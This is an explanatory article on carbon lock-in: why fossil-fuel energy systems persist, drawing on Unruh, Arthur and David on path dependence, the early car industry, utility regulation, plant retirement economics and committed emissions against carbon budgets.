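# Carbon lock-in: how fossil-fuel energy systems resist change, and what this suggests about dependence on AI

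## What carbon lock-in is and where the idea came from

Carbon lock-in is the tendency of economies that run on coal, oil and gas to keep running on them after people have learned of the harm and found alternatives. A power station lasts for decades. Engineers train on existing equipment, governments write laws and subsidies around it, and households plan their lives around cheap fuel. Each of these makes the others harder to change. *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) combined these factors into a single account.

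Unruh wanted to explain why carbon-saving equipment was spreading so slowly when it seemed to pay for itself. Variable-speed motors and plants that supply both heat and power, for example, were already on sale. In 1980 the UK Department of Energy found cost-effective ways to reduce the energy used per unit of national output by 20%. Ten years later, after those savings had been made, a second study found ways to save another 20%. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the international body that assesses climate research, concluded that human activity was discernibly affecting the climate. Governments were meanwhile subsidising fossil fuels by an estimated $200 billion a year.

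Economists who modelled the economy as a whole argued that, in an efficient market, a bargain that nobody takes must carry costs that the engineers left out. That objection is still made today. DNV's *Chart of the month* (2026) says fossil fuels persist not only because of historical momentum but also because they are energy-dense, easy to transport and relatively cheap. Other researchers blamed poor decisions inside firms and households, where the person who buys the equipment may lack information or may not be the one who pays the fuel bill. Unruh thought both explanations useful but too narrow, and looked for causes in whole technological systems and the institutions around them.

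### The fossil share of world energy

*Carbon Lock-In*, a 2016 review by Seto, Davis, Unruh and colleagues, put the fossil share of the world's energy at roughly 80%, using data from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Oil, gas and coal still accounted for 80% in the IEA's data for 2025, according to *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide*, by the Bavarian innovation agency Bayern Innovativ. Both figures are round, so the share could have changed by a percentage point or so.

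The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) gives a higher figure, 86% for 2025. The difference between this and the 80% from 2016 does not reflect a rise, because the two figures come from separate statistical series. Evans and Nam (2026) point out in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* that 86.2% is a record low in the Energy Institute's series, down from 91% in 1986.

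Evans and Nam also explain why a share of this kind overstates the role of fossil fuels. The Energy Institute counts the energy in coal, oil and gas as it enters the system, but counts wind and solar power by the electricity that comes out. A coal plant that burns three units of coal to make one unit of electricity adds three units to the total, while a wind farm with the same output adds one. About two thirds of all primary energy is wasted before it moves a car or warms a room, and the world would not have to replace that part.

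Growth rates are more informative than the share. According to Evans and Nam, wind and solar output grew fivefold over the past decade, but coal, oil and gas also grew, by 6%, 9% and 21%. Every source reached a record in 2025. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in February 2026 cut off a large part of the world's oil and gas trade, but it has changed the outlook less than one might expect. Beer (2026), in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*, reports that the IEA's November outlook has only incremental reductions in fossil demand in four of its five scenarios. This evidence does not prove lock-in, because rising demand and cheap fuel could produce the same numbers without any influence from history. The case for lock-in has to rest on its mechanisms.

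### Path dependence, from keyboards to power grids

Carbon lock-in is based on path dependence, which means that the outcome of a process depends on the order of early events as well as on present costs and preferences. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue. You draw a ball without looking, return it, add another of the same colour, and repeat. The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue, but if it is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds. By the thousandth draw, one more ball shifts the proportions by a tenth of a percentage point at most. The mix settles at a level that depends mostly on the first few draws. With this starting pair, every final mix is equally likely, so someone who found the urn nine-tenths red at the end would learn nothing about the merits of red.

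The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used this kind of urn to explain the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of an early machine to stop its typebars from jamming, and the arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs without typebars had no jamming problem, and some had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Even so, the industry was converging on QWERTY by the mid-1890s.

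David's explanation is based on touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which typists learned on Remingtons. Firms wanted machines that the available typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most firms owned, so each choice of QWERTY made the next more likely. Changing the keys at the factory was also getting cheaper, while retraining a growing body of typists was getting more expensive, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

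Accounts differ on how bad the winning layout was. David called QWERTY the "wrong system" and cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists retrained on a rival layout made up the cost of retraining within ten days. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concludes that the layout was about the best solution the designers of 1873 could have found to a serious but temporary problem. Both may be right, since a layout that dealt well with jamming typebars may not suit a machine without them. David also wrote that the QWERTY story did not establish how much of the world works this way.

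W. Brian Arthur generalized the argument in a 1989 article on competing technologies. He studied technologies with increasing returns, which become cheaper or more useful as more people adopt them. An early lead can then reinforce itself, and, in Unruh's summary, timing and circumstance may decide the winner as much as quality does.

David later warned against taking the word "lock-in" too literally, in a paper quoted in *Unlocking "lock-in" and path dependency* (Goldstein, Neimark and colleagues, 2023). He said a hasty reader might suppose that past events had created the stability. The keyboard layout is stable because of present incentives, since typists still gain by learning the layout everyone else uses. Past events only determined which layout would have that advantage. This distinction is important for anyone trying to undo a lock-in, because a government can change present incentives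 but not the events of the 1890s.

In 1983 the historian Thomas Hughes, writing about the growth of electric power networks, described technological momentum, the tendency of a large, mature technical system to keep its direction because so many people and assets are committed to it. In a passage Unruh quotes, Hughes traces how this momentum built up. Manufacturers first invested in plants that made the new machinery. Schools then taught the technology, research institutes worked on its hardest problems, and a growing number of engineers, managers and skilled workers "invested their experience and competence" in it. Someone with twenty years' training in steam turbines has something to lose if turbines are replaced, even if they own no shares in the industry.

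Economists and political scientists were meanwhile applying path dependence to institutions, meaning laws and customs. Douglass North argued in 1990 that institutions also have increasing returns. Organisations learn to prosper under a given set of rules and then have reason to defend it. Paul Pierson extended the argument to politics in 2000, the same year as Unruh's article. Seto and colleagues draw on Pierson to argue that politics is more prone to lock-in than markets are, partly because politicians have short time horizons and a bias towards the status quo.

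Earlier writers had described the persistence of technologies and of institutions. Unruh argued that in energy each sustains the other, and called the combination the techno-institutional complex, meaning a technological system together with the firms, professions, rules and public bodies that grew up with it and sustain it. On this view, the subsidies made sense because governments had built many of the relevant laws and ministries to help the fossil system expand, and those bodies continued to do so.

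Unruh offered this as a narrative rather than a formal model, and conceded that modelling of how technologies and institutions evolve together was too undeveloped to test the causal claims. This gap has not fully closed. Goldstein and colleagues find that much of the later literature leaves it unclear whether "lock-in" is meant as a theory that explains why something has not changed or only as a description of the lack of change.

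### Three types of lock-in

Seto and colleagues sorted the subject into three types, according to what does the holding.

Infrastructural and technological lock-in comes from long-lived physical things. Power plants and boilers burn the fuel directly. Pipelines, refineries and filling stations process or deliver it, and because they have few other uses, their owners want people to keep burning it. Buildings and street layouts fix how much energy people will need, sometimes for longer than any power plant lasts. A typical building stands for 20 to 30 years in a country like China and for more than a century in Australia or New Zealand.

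Institutional lock-in comes from laws, regulations and the ways governments make decisions. Accident plays little part here, unlike in the keyboard story. Seto and colleagues stress that powerful groups create this type of lock-in on purpose, by writing rules that favour them and are hard to repeal. An outcome that looks like a failure for society as a whole can be what those groups wanted.

Behavioural lock-in comes from habits and shared norms. A choice that first took some thought, such as how to get to work, becomes automatic with repetition, and people stop looking for alternatives. Habits are easiest to break when something else in life changes. In a study of 14,000 Brussels residents, people who had recently moved were more likely to apply for energy subsidies than people who had lived in the same home for over three years. Other routines are shared across a society. People can be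 comfortable across a fair range of indoor temperatures, but buildings were standardised at around 22°C, partly because of the needs of electronic equipment, and heating and cooling systems now keep them there. Behavioural lock-in is the least studied of the three types, and Seto and colleagues acknowledge that there is little comparable evidence on how long it lasts.

They also hold that the types reinforce one another, so that a change in one meets resistance from the others. That seems too strong as a general rule, since in their own account of Germany, change in one type made the others easier to change. A law that rewarded investment in renewable power brought in money and enlarged the industry, whose associations then lobbied to keep the law. Established power companies tried to overturn it and failed, which reassured investors and sped up the industry's growth.

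The German case also illustrates why Seto and colleagues call lock-in itself "normatively neutral". Lock-in favours whatever is already in place, which can be good or bad. Carbon lock-in counts as bad because it obstructs a change that most governments say they want. The same forces could protect a clean system once it existed, and Seto and colleagues suggest using them deliberately, for example by passing climate laws with no expiry date. They also warn that many of the decisions behind today's fossil system looked beneficial at the time. An established clean technology can also shut out a better one. In 2016 US federal agencies were spending far less on research into perovskite, a promising solar material, than on the silicon cells that already dominated the market.

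### Sunk costs, carbon prices and the carbon budget

Much of the argument about how firmly lock-in holds rests on comparing the cost of running an old plant with the cost of building and running a new one. The money spent building the old plant is a sunk cost. Its owner cannot recover it by closing the plant, so it should not affect the decision to keep running, and only fuel and upkeep count. For a new plant, the relevant figure is the full levelised cost, which is the average cost per unit of electricity over the plant's life, including construction, fuel and upkeep. An old coal plant can therefore be cheaper to keep running than a cleaner plant is to build and run, even if the cleaner plant would easily have been cheaper had both been new.

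A carbon price, which is a charge per tonne of carbon dioxide set by a tax or by tradable permits, can tip the balance. If the old plant costs *c* to run per megawatt-hour and emits *e* tonnes in doing so, and a carbon-free replacement has a levelised cost of *L*, the owner gains by switching once the price passes

(*L* − *c*) / *e*

With running costs of $30, a replacement at $50 and one tonne of emissions per megawatt-hour, the threshold is $20 a tonne. For real thresholds, Seto and colleagues report estimates from 2015 of up to $100 a tonne for coal plants and more than $1,000 for petrol and diesel cars already on the road. Replacements have become much cheaper since then, so the figures are a better guide to the order of the thresholds than to their current values.

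The carbon budget is how much carbon dioxide the world can still emit while keeping a given chance of staying below a given level of warming. Seto and colleagues cite an estimate that the equipment in use in 2013 would, if it ran for its normal life, emit half the budget for an even chance of staying below 2°C.

Unruh described carbon lock-in as persistent but not permanent. Gas lighting replaced whale oil and then gave way to electricity, freight moved from canals to railways and then to lorries, and a techno-institutional complex can only delay its replacement. For most technologies, a delay of a few decades would be a nuisance, but carbon dioxide accumulates, so each year of delay uses up part of a finite carbon budget. Seto and colleagues put the emission cuts needed for goals like those of the 2015 Paris Agreement at 5–10% a year. Energy-related emissions rose by around 0.4% in 2025,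 to a record of more than 38 billion tonnes, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*.

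## How increasing returns and institutions entrench a technology

Unruh's account of how one technology shuts out its rivals begins with four sources of increasing returns, which he takes from Arthur's work.

The most familiar source of increasing returns is economies of scale. A carmaker pays for its designs and machine tools once, so each car's share of that cost falls as the company makes more cars. In 1917, according to McKinsey Quarterly, the Stanley company made about 500 steam cars and charged $2,550 for a four-passenger model. Ford made more than 600,000 petrol Model Ts that year and charged $360 for a five-seat model. The cars were not equivalent, so scale does not explain the whole price gap.

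Makers also learn from experience. In *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, the economic historian Foreman-Peck gives results from French motor races where nearly all the finishers had petrol engines. The average speed rose from 12 miles an hour in 1895 to 31 in 1900, although the later race was much shorter.

Unruh's third source of increasing returns is adaptive expectations. As a technology spreads, buyers and producers grow more confident that it works and will last. Someone who expects to find spare parts in ten years is more likely to buy a car today. By 1900, writers in magazines such as *Motor Age* were predicting a great future for the car.

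The last source is network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as its network grows. A telephone, for example, is more useful when more people have one. The effect is less direct for cars, where more drivers attract more fuel stations, which in turn make cars more useful. *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision* (2022) reports results consistent with this effect for electric car sales and charging points in 422 Norwegian municipalities between 2010 and 2017.

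All four effects are strongest while a technology is young. Later the savings run out and returns level off, so an early advantage can matter more than a larger one gained late.

### Arthur's model with numbers

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of his 1989 article, worked out what increasing returns do to a market. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each must choose at once and keep the choice. Half of them, type R, have a natural preference for A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. Everyone also values a technology more if others already use it. If *nA* people have adopted A so far and *nB* have adopted B, the values might be:

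| Adopter | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + *nA* | 7 + *nB* |
| Type S | 7 + *nA* | 10 + *nB* |

The first arrivals follow their own taste, because an R adopter gains 3 by choosing A when the numbers are level. Now suppose that B has pulled ahead by ten adopters to six. To the next R adopter A is worth 16 and B is worth 17, so even someone who prefers A takes B. That makes B's lead five, and the next R adopter has still more reason to follow. In general, R adopters switch to B when

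7 + *nB* > 10 + *nA*, which means *nB* − *nA* > 3

By the same arithmetic, S adopters switch to A once A leads by more than 3. From then on everyone chooses the leader.

Until one side gets that far ahead, the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses. If people who are indifferent follow their natural taste, it takes 16 arrivals on average for one technology to get four ahead. A lead of one gives a technology a five in eight chance of taking the market, and a lead of three gives it seven in eight. An observer who knew everyone's preferences, but not the order of arrival, could predict that one technology would win but not which one.

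Lock-in is not necessarily a bad result. With the values in the table, A and B suit the population equally well, so it hardly matters which one wins. But a worse technology can win if the returns grow at different rates. Suppose everyone values A at 10 + *nA* and B at 7 + 2*nB*. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after that, because B never gets its first user. Yet from the fifth adopter onwards, each person would have been better off if everyone had chosen B from the start. This outcome doesn't depend on luck, because each person chooses the option that is better at the time and has no reason to accept B's lower initial value to help it develop.

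The model also explains why the timing of a subsidy matters. In the original version, a subsidy of 1 to each adopter of B, offered from the start, raises B's chance of winning from 50% to 62.5%, and a subsidy of 4 leads everyone to choose B. Once A leads by 100, a subsidy below 97 changes nobody's choice, and one above 103 moves everyone to B. Arthur therefore advised governments that favour a technology to support it early, but he recognised that nobody may know at that stage which technology deserves the support.

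These results depend on strong assumptions. Nobody in the model can wait to see what others do, and nobody owns a technology or can cut its price to win early users. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that owners and investors can often profit by backing a better technology that would otherwise lose. Arthur also noted that both technologies can survive if the gains from adoption run out soon enough.

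Arthur expected power generation to be an exception. Most ways of generating electricity rely on inputs that become scarcer or more expensive as demand grows, as when a country has already used its best sites for dams. Such technologies tend to share a market, and Arthur thought they would do so fairly efficiently. This complicates Unruh's argument, because his two main examples are cars and electricity. It suggests that the rules and organisations around coal and gas plants do more to keep them in place than increasing returns do.

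### How petrol beat steam and electricity

In 1900 American manufacturers built 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 cars with petrol engines, according to census figures that Foreman-Peck reproduces. Four years later they built 21,692 cars, and all but 300 had internal combustion engines.

Unruh presents this reversal as a case of lock-in. He writes that in 1885 petrol seemed the least promising option because it was the noisiest and most dangerous. But it was very cheap, because it was a hazardous by-product of making kerosene. He also cites two chance events: drivers of steam cars could no longer refill their boilers at horse troughs after the troughs closed, and a petrol car's victory in an 1895 race led the manufacturer Ransom Olds to switch to petrol engines.

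The dates do not fit this story well. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, dates the closing of the troughs to 1914, during an outbreak of hoof-and-mouth disease. American makers had mostly given up steam cars a decade earlier. Arthur thought petrol had gained its decisive edge between 1896 and 1898, but petrol cars still came third in the count for 1900.

Foreman-Peck argues that chance had little to do with the petrol car's success over the steam car. Steam cars were simpler to make, partly because they needed no gearbox, and in 1900 the average American one cost $682, compared with $938 for a petrol car. But they used far more fuel. In a 1902 trial in the United States, steam cars averaged 8.4 miles to the gallon and petrol cars 16.1. Americans paid 11 to 14 cents for a gallon of petrol, which steam cars also burned, while Europeans paid perhaps twice as much. A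 car that was cheap to buy but used a lot of fuel therefore made sense in America for a time, but it made less sense once cars became reliable enough to drive long distances.

European makers had mostly chosen petrol from the start. Of the firms that entered the industry between 1895 and 1904, 292 of 322 in France used internal combustion engines, as did 294 of 334 in Britain and 80 of 94 in Germany. Steam lost despite an early lead in production. Locomobile built its steam car in greater numbers than any petrol car of the time, and Ford moved to large-scale production only in 1908, after petrol had already beaten steam.

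Foreman-Peck calculates that if steam had had an even chance in each of the four countries, it would have lost in all four only 6.25% of the time. This assumes that the four outcomes were independent. But by his own evidence, American firms copied European cars, so the probability of steam losing in all four would have been higher. The fuel costs are better evidence for his view than this calculation.

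The slow spread of electricity grids was a major reason early electric cars lost out, according to *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption* (Taalbi and Nielsen, 2021). Taalbi and Nielsen used data on more than 36,000 American car models to estimate what had led manufacturers to choose one engine over another. In their simulations, grids that spread 15 or 20 years earlier would have tipped the balance towards electric cars, above all in cities. *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (Bakker, 2021) reports an estimated market share for electric cars of 68–79% if the grid had developed 20 years earlier.

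Estimates of what would have happened otherwise depend heavily on the model used. In Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, Taalbi and Nielsen themselves think the most plausible alternative was a divided market, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars for touring and the countryside. Foreman-Peck describes early electrics as costly, heavy and in need of a charge every 16 miles, while Taalbi and Nielsen find that electrics were good value for their performance and had an average range of about 90 miles by the 1910s. These accounts differ partly because batteries improved between the early models and the 1910s.

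If Taalbi and Nielsen are right, the order of events mattered. Manufacturers settled on petrol before most homes had electricity, and they did not switch back to electric cars when the grid reached those homes. The grid grew slowly because private utilities saw little profit in serving households and the federal government did not lend money for rural lines until the 1930s. The car is therefore a fair example of path dependence, but luck is a poor explanation for the outcome because the grid's slow growth was no small accident.

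### Firms, suppliers and lenders

Innovation researchers call the version of a product that wins such a contest the dominant design. Once there is one, firms mostly stop experimenting with other designs and compete to make the standard one more cheaply, and many of them fail. Unruh writes that 1,900 American firms made petrol cars in the 1890s, a few dozen were left by the 1920s, and by 1955 General Motors, Ford and Chrysler had 90% of the American market.

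The first of those numbers looks far too high. The industry did shrink to a handful of firms, but from hundreds rather than thousands. It built only 4,192 cars in the United States in 1900, and Foreman-Peck's data show only 630 firms entering it between 1895 and 1904, including makers of cars with every kind of engine. Klepper's *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* counts well over 200 producers in 1909, and EBSCO's *Number of U.S. Automakers Falls to Forty-Four* gives 88 in 1921 and 44 in 1927.

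The surviving firms organise themselves around the dominant design. General Motors divided engine development among 22 teams, each responsible for a part such as the ignition or the fuel system. Engineers in an ignition team get better at ignition, which is of no use in an electric car. Unruh argues that such skills become a handicap when a different technology arrives. Established firms tend to respond by improving the old design, and he finds that this has usually only postponed its replacement. Radical changes more often come from new firms, which have no investment in the old design to protect.

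A carmaker also depends on other industries. Oil refiners, glassmakers, rubber companies and road builders bought equipment that gained value as the number of cars grew. Common standards, such as octane ratings for petrol, gave them the confidence to invest, because each knew what the others would supply. The same standards make it hard to introduce anything that does not fit them. A company with a car that runs on a new fuel needs fuel suppliers and garages to change at the same time, and each would rather wait until the others have moved. Economists call this excess inertia, and it can stop a change that would leave all of them better off.

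Finance also favours the established design. Between 1952 and 1995, American companies paid for nearly 90% of their investment out of their own earnings. Firms that had profited from existing technology therefore controlled most of the money for new equipment, and they tended to spend it on what they already did well. Banks prefer borrowers with collateral and a record of repaying debt, which also favours incumbents. Newcomers often have to turn to venture capital or government research programmes, which cost more or set stricter conditions. The 90% figure covers companies in general, not energy companies, and it shows only who controlled the money, not why they chose existing technology, since earnings can pay for a new technology as easily as an old one.

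### Professions, associations and the state

As car ownership spread, the YMCA worked with automobile clubs to set up schools for mechanics, and universities opened departments of highway and automobile engineering. The Society of Automotive Engineers dates from 1905 and the car workers' union from 1936. These bodies spread skills the industry needed and gave many people outside the car companies a reason to want more cars. Unruh also thinks professions are conservative about method, so an approach students learn as standard practice can stay in the curriculum for a long time.

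Organised groups can then lobby. The Portland Cement Association, the American Automobile Association, the Rubber Association of America and the National Paving Brick Association, for example, all pressed the US government to build roads. They had little in common except that each would gain from more driving. Fuel taxes later helped to pay for the roads, so more driving brought in more money for road building, which encouraged more driving.

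Unruh treats government as especially important because it can override the market and because its rules tend to outlast the conditions that produced them. He cites an estimate that laws and government structures change over decades, and customs and values over centuries. Governments usually support a whole technological system rather than a particular company. For example, the US government was extending the road network and protecting oil supplies in the same years that it sued General Motors for breaking competition law.

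Electricity is the clearest case. In the late 1880s, Thomas Edison's direct current competed with alternating current, which George Westinghouse backed. Edison's system could not send power even two kilometres, so it would have needed many small local stations. Alternating current could travel much further, and its victory made large central power stations possible. Most governments concluded that such a network was a natural monopoly, meaning one company could serve an area more cheaply than several. Many took ownership of their networks, while the United States left its own mostly in private hands and regulated them closely.

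Under this kind of regulation, a company gives up the freedom to set its own prices, and in exchange the regulator sets prices that cover its costs and pay a return on its investment. If a company builds a power station for $1 billion and the regulator allows a return of 8%, customers' bills cover fuel and upkeep, plus about $80 million for the investors in the first year. Customers cannot switch suppliers, so the money comes in even if the station proves to be a poor choice. Unruh puts typical returns at 5–10% before inflation, which is low for an ordinary business but attractive for an investment that he describes as free of risk. A small risk remains, since a regulator can refuse to let the company charge customers for spending it considers imprudent.

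A company on these terms earns more by building more, and has little reason to risk an unfamiliar technology. Regulators are cautious too, because they could lose their jobs over a blackout but probably not over an overcautious choice of power station. Some later work for the companies they regulated. Unruh remarks that handling the regulator becomes as important a skill for a power company as running its generators.

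He describes the result as a cycle. The regulator approves a new power station, and the larger system produces cheaper and more reliable electricity. People connect their homes and manufacturers invent appliances, so demand rises and the regulator approves another station. Nobody has to act in bad faith, and for decades the cycle brought cheap power to people who had never had any. In a techno-institutional complex like this one, the technology creates the demand and the organisations, and those organisations then pay for more of it.

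### Ways out, and what Unruh left unmeasured

The sequel, *Escaping carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2002), distinguished three ways to cut emissions from such a system. One is to treat them at the end of the pipe and leave everything else alone, for example by capturing carbon dioxide from a coal plant's chimney. Another is to change some parts but keep the overall system, as when wind farms replace coal plants on the same grid. The most disruptive is to replace the whole system, perhaps with one in which homes and businesses generate and store most of their own power. End-of-pipe treatment threatens the fewest people and does the least to loosen lock-in, because the mines, power stations and engineers all keep their roles.

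Unruh doubted that a techno-institutional complex would create the conditions for its own replacement, because the people with the power to change the rules have built their businesses and careers on them. He concluded that outside pressure was probably necessary. It is hard to say what counts as outside, though, because his complex includes ministries, universities, trade unions and customers' habits, which leaves few people in an industrial country to apply the pressure. Germany's law rewarding investment in renewable power, for example, came from the country's own parliament.

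An outside shock does not always help a country move away from fossil fuels. *Decarbonization under geoeconomic distress* examines Germany after Russian gas supplies stopped in 2022. The shock's effect on day-to-day operations set back decarbonization in the short term, and its political effects were mixed. A country that suddenly loses one fossil fuel may first turn to another that it already has the equipment to burn.

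Unruh's framework cannot be used to calculate how large a shock would have to be to break the lock-in. His diagrams have arrows between regulators, power companies and customers but no quantities, so they cannot show whether finance matters more than standards, or which change would weaken the system most. In Arthur's model, by contrast, anyone who knows the values can calculate the lead at which the market locks in and the subsidy that would reverse it.

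The lack of measurement also makes it easy to apply the idea to almost any failure to change. One of Unruh's examples is American air traffic control, where the federal agency in charge had spent nearly two decades and more than $41 billion on modernisation and was still using equipment designs from the 1950s and 1960s. The cause could be lock-in or a badly run project, and telling which would require knowing what a well-run agency could have done under the same rules. Taalbi and Nielsen attempted such a comparison for electricity grids and cars, but it needed data on 36,000 car models and covers only one link in Unruh's account.

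## Long-lived plants, committed emissions and stranded assets

Researchers can measure physical equipment better than any other part of carbon lock-in. They know the size, age and fuel of most of the world's power plants, so they can estimate what it would take to close one early and how much carbon dioxide it will emit otherwise.

### When an owner closes a working plant

By the rule given earlier, an owner gains by replacing an old plant with a carbon-free one once the carbon price passes (*L* − *c*) / *e*, where *L* is the levelised cost of the replacement, and *c* and *e* are the old plant's running cost and emissions per megawatt-hour. If the replacement emits *r* tonnes per megawatt-hour, the owner has to pay the carbon price on those as well, and the threshold rises to

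(*L* − *c*) / (*e* − *r*)

Rhoden (2026), in *Optimal Retirement of European Fossil Fuel Power Plants*, gives figures for a worked example. A European hard coal plant spends €11.60 on fuel per megawatt-hour and emits 0.867 tonnes. It also needs €37,000 of fixed upkeep a year for each megawatt of capacity, however much it runs. At 19% of full output, the European average, the upkeep comes to about €22 per megawatt-hour and the total running cost to about €34. If wind power with enough storage to back it up cost €70, the owner would gain by switching at a carbon price above

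(70 − 34) / 0.867 ≈ €42 a tonne

A coal plant that ran at 53% of full output would spread its upkeep over more electricity, lowering its running cost to about €20 and raising the threshold to about €58. New wind and solar farms therefore make a coal plant easier to close even before they replace it, because they cut the hours it runs. A gas plant is a poorer replacement because it emits 0.358 tonnes per megawatt-hour. At the same €70, the switch would require a carbon price of about €71.

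An owner who sells into a wholesale market can close a plant without building a replacement, so the decision depends only on whether the electricity price covers the plant's running costs. Rhoden modelled this decision for 850 European plants, with electricity at €80 per megawatt-hour. On those figures, a plant burning lignite, a low-grade brown coal, has about €66 per megawatt-hour left after fuel and upkeep. It emits just over a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so it breaks even at a carbon price of about €63 a tonne. A gas plant emits much less but has only about €14 left, so it breaks even at about €39 a tonne. A rising carbon price would therefore close the cleaner gas plants before the lignite plants.

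Uncertainty about future carbon prices also delays closure. Owners cannot reopen a dismantled plant, so they may keep a slightly unprofitable one open in case the carbon price falls. In Rhoden's model, the owner of a hard coal plant closes it at a carbon price of €41.90 a tonne if the price is certain to stay there. If the price could later rise or fall by half, with the same average, the owner waits until it reaches €46.90. In an earlier study that Rhoden cites, the threshold for a coal station was €162 when the owner could shut it temporarily, and €45.60 when the only choice was to keep running it or close it permanently.

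At a carbon price of €80, roughly the EU average in 2025, every plant in Rhoden's model closes immediately. Europe's real plants did not. The model leaves out payments for keeping a plant available and high prices during shortages, both of which help plants that seldom run. It also holds the electricity price fixed, although each closure would tend to raise it for the remaining plants. Rhoden presents the results as a guide to the order in which plants would close, not as a forecast.

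The rule works least well for regulated power companies in the United States, which earn a set return on the value of their plants. A company loses that return if it closes a plant early, so it has a reason to count money already spent on the plant, which a wholesale seller would ignore. In *Does Regulation Distort Exit Decisions?*, Davis and Weber (2025) followed American coal and gas units from 2010 to 2023. Regulated units were 45% less likely to close than unregulated ones, which implies that they run 8.4 years longer on average.

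Davis and Weber found a similar gap for publicly owned utilities, which have no shareholders and no guaranteed return, so the return cannot be the whole explanation. Both kinds of company can pass higher costs on to customers, which may matter as much. RMI, a non-profit energy research group, reports that American utilities that can do this tend to run coal and gas plants even at a loss. States with cheap electricity were more likely to keep regulation, so regulated and unregulated units may also differ in other ways. Davis and Weber removed many of these differences by comparing units within the same region and year.

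### Committed emissions

Committed emissions are the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will emit if it runs for its normal life at its normal rate. For a power plant, the calculation is

capacity × hours in a year × utilisation × emissions per megawatt-hour × remaining years

A 1-gigawatt coal plant running at 53% utilisation generates about 4.6 million megawatt-hours a year. At 0.867 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, it emits about 4 million tonnes a year, or 161 million tonnes over a 40-year life.

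How much a plant has left to emit depends heavily on its age. According to Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, the average coal plant in China was 11.1 years old in 2018, which would leave a plant of this size with 116 million tonnes still to emit. The average American coal plant was 39.6 years old and would have less than 2 million tonnes left. The American figure is probably too low, since many plants run beyond 40 years, and five more years would add 20 million tonnes.

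*Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure* (Davis et al., 2010) applied this approach to the world's equipment and estimated that it would emit 496 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2010 and 2060, with a range of 282 to 701 billion. If nobody had built any more, warming would have reached about 1.3°C, and the atmospheric concentration of carbon dioxide would have stayed below 430 parts per million. People have since built more, and the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts this year's concentration at 427.7 parts per million.

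Tong and colleagues re-estimated committed emissions at 658 billion tonnes, using detailed records of the equipment in use in 2018. Power plants accounted for 54% of this and industry for 25%. Road vehicles emitted almost as much each year as industry did, but transport accounted for only 10% because people typically scrap a car after about 15 years. Power plants that companies were planning or building would have added 188 billion tonnes, for a total of 846 billion.

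The estimate of 658 billion tonnes has a range of 226 to 1,479 billion, which reflects different assumptions rather than statistical error. At the low end, power and industrial plants run for 20 years at 20% of capacity, probably too little to earn back their cost, according to Tong and colleagues. At the high end, they run for 60 years at 80%. If utilisation stays at its historical level, each extra five years of life adds 70–100 billion tonnes. A government can therefore cut committed emissions a good deal by getting plants to run less, without closing any.

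When Tong and colleagues published their count, the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C was 420–580 billion tonnes, already less than existing equipment would emit. The Global Carbon Project now puts it at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of current emissions. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives 130 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C and 30 billion for an 83% chance.

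The 2018 count can't be compared directly with these budgets, because the equipment has since emitted part of its total and companies have added more. Fossil emissions this year are about 38 billion tonnes. To stay within 150 billion, they would have to fall in a straight line to zero in about eight years, even with no emissions from deforestation. A Chinese coal plant that was of average age in 2018 still has about 20 years of normal life left. JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026) reports that none of the pathways scientists have assessed now keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout, and that the lowest peak is about 1.7°C.

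Higher warming limits allow more emissions. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) lists budgets of 525 billion tonnes for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C. In October 2026, Rhoden was still using about 650 billion tonnes for emissions from existing equipment. If that is roughly right today, running this equipment as normal would exceed the 1.7°C budget and use about 60% of the 2°C budget. Existing equipment does not by itself rule out 2°C, but it leaves limited room for new equipment that burns fossil fuel.

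Another method is to count the fuel in oilfields, gasfields and mines that companies have already developed. Oil Change International, a campaign group that argues for closing many of these projects early, calculates in *Existing Fossil Fuels Threaten Pollution 7x the 1.5°C Carbon Budget* (2026) that burning all of this fuel would release 897 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly seven times a budget of 130 billion. The calculation updates a peer-reviewed study from 2022, but it assumes that owners extract all of the fuel. The ratio is also high largely because the budget has become so small, and it would double if the budget halved. Adding the 897 billion to the total for equipment would count some emissions twice, because much of the coal in the mines is the coal that power plants will burn.

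### Which equipment is hardest to displace

Erickson et al. (2015), in *Assessing carbon lock-in*, examined which new investments would make later emissions cuts most difficult. They compared two International Energy Agency scenarios for 2015–2030, one in which countries carried on as before and one consistent with limiting warming to 2°C. The extra equipment built in the first scenario would emit 270 billion tonnes over its lifetime, including 200 billion from coal plants, 25 billion from gas plants and 14 billion from passenger cars.

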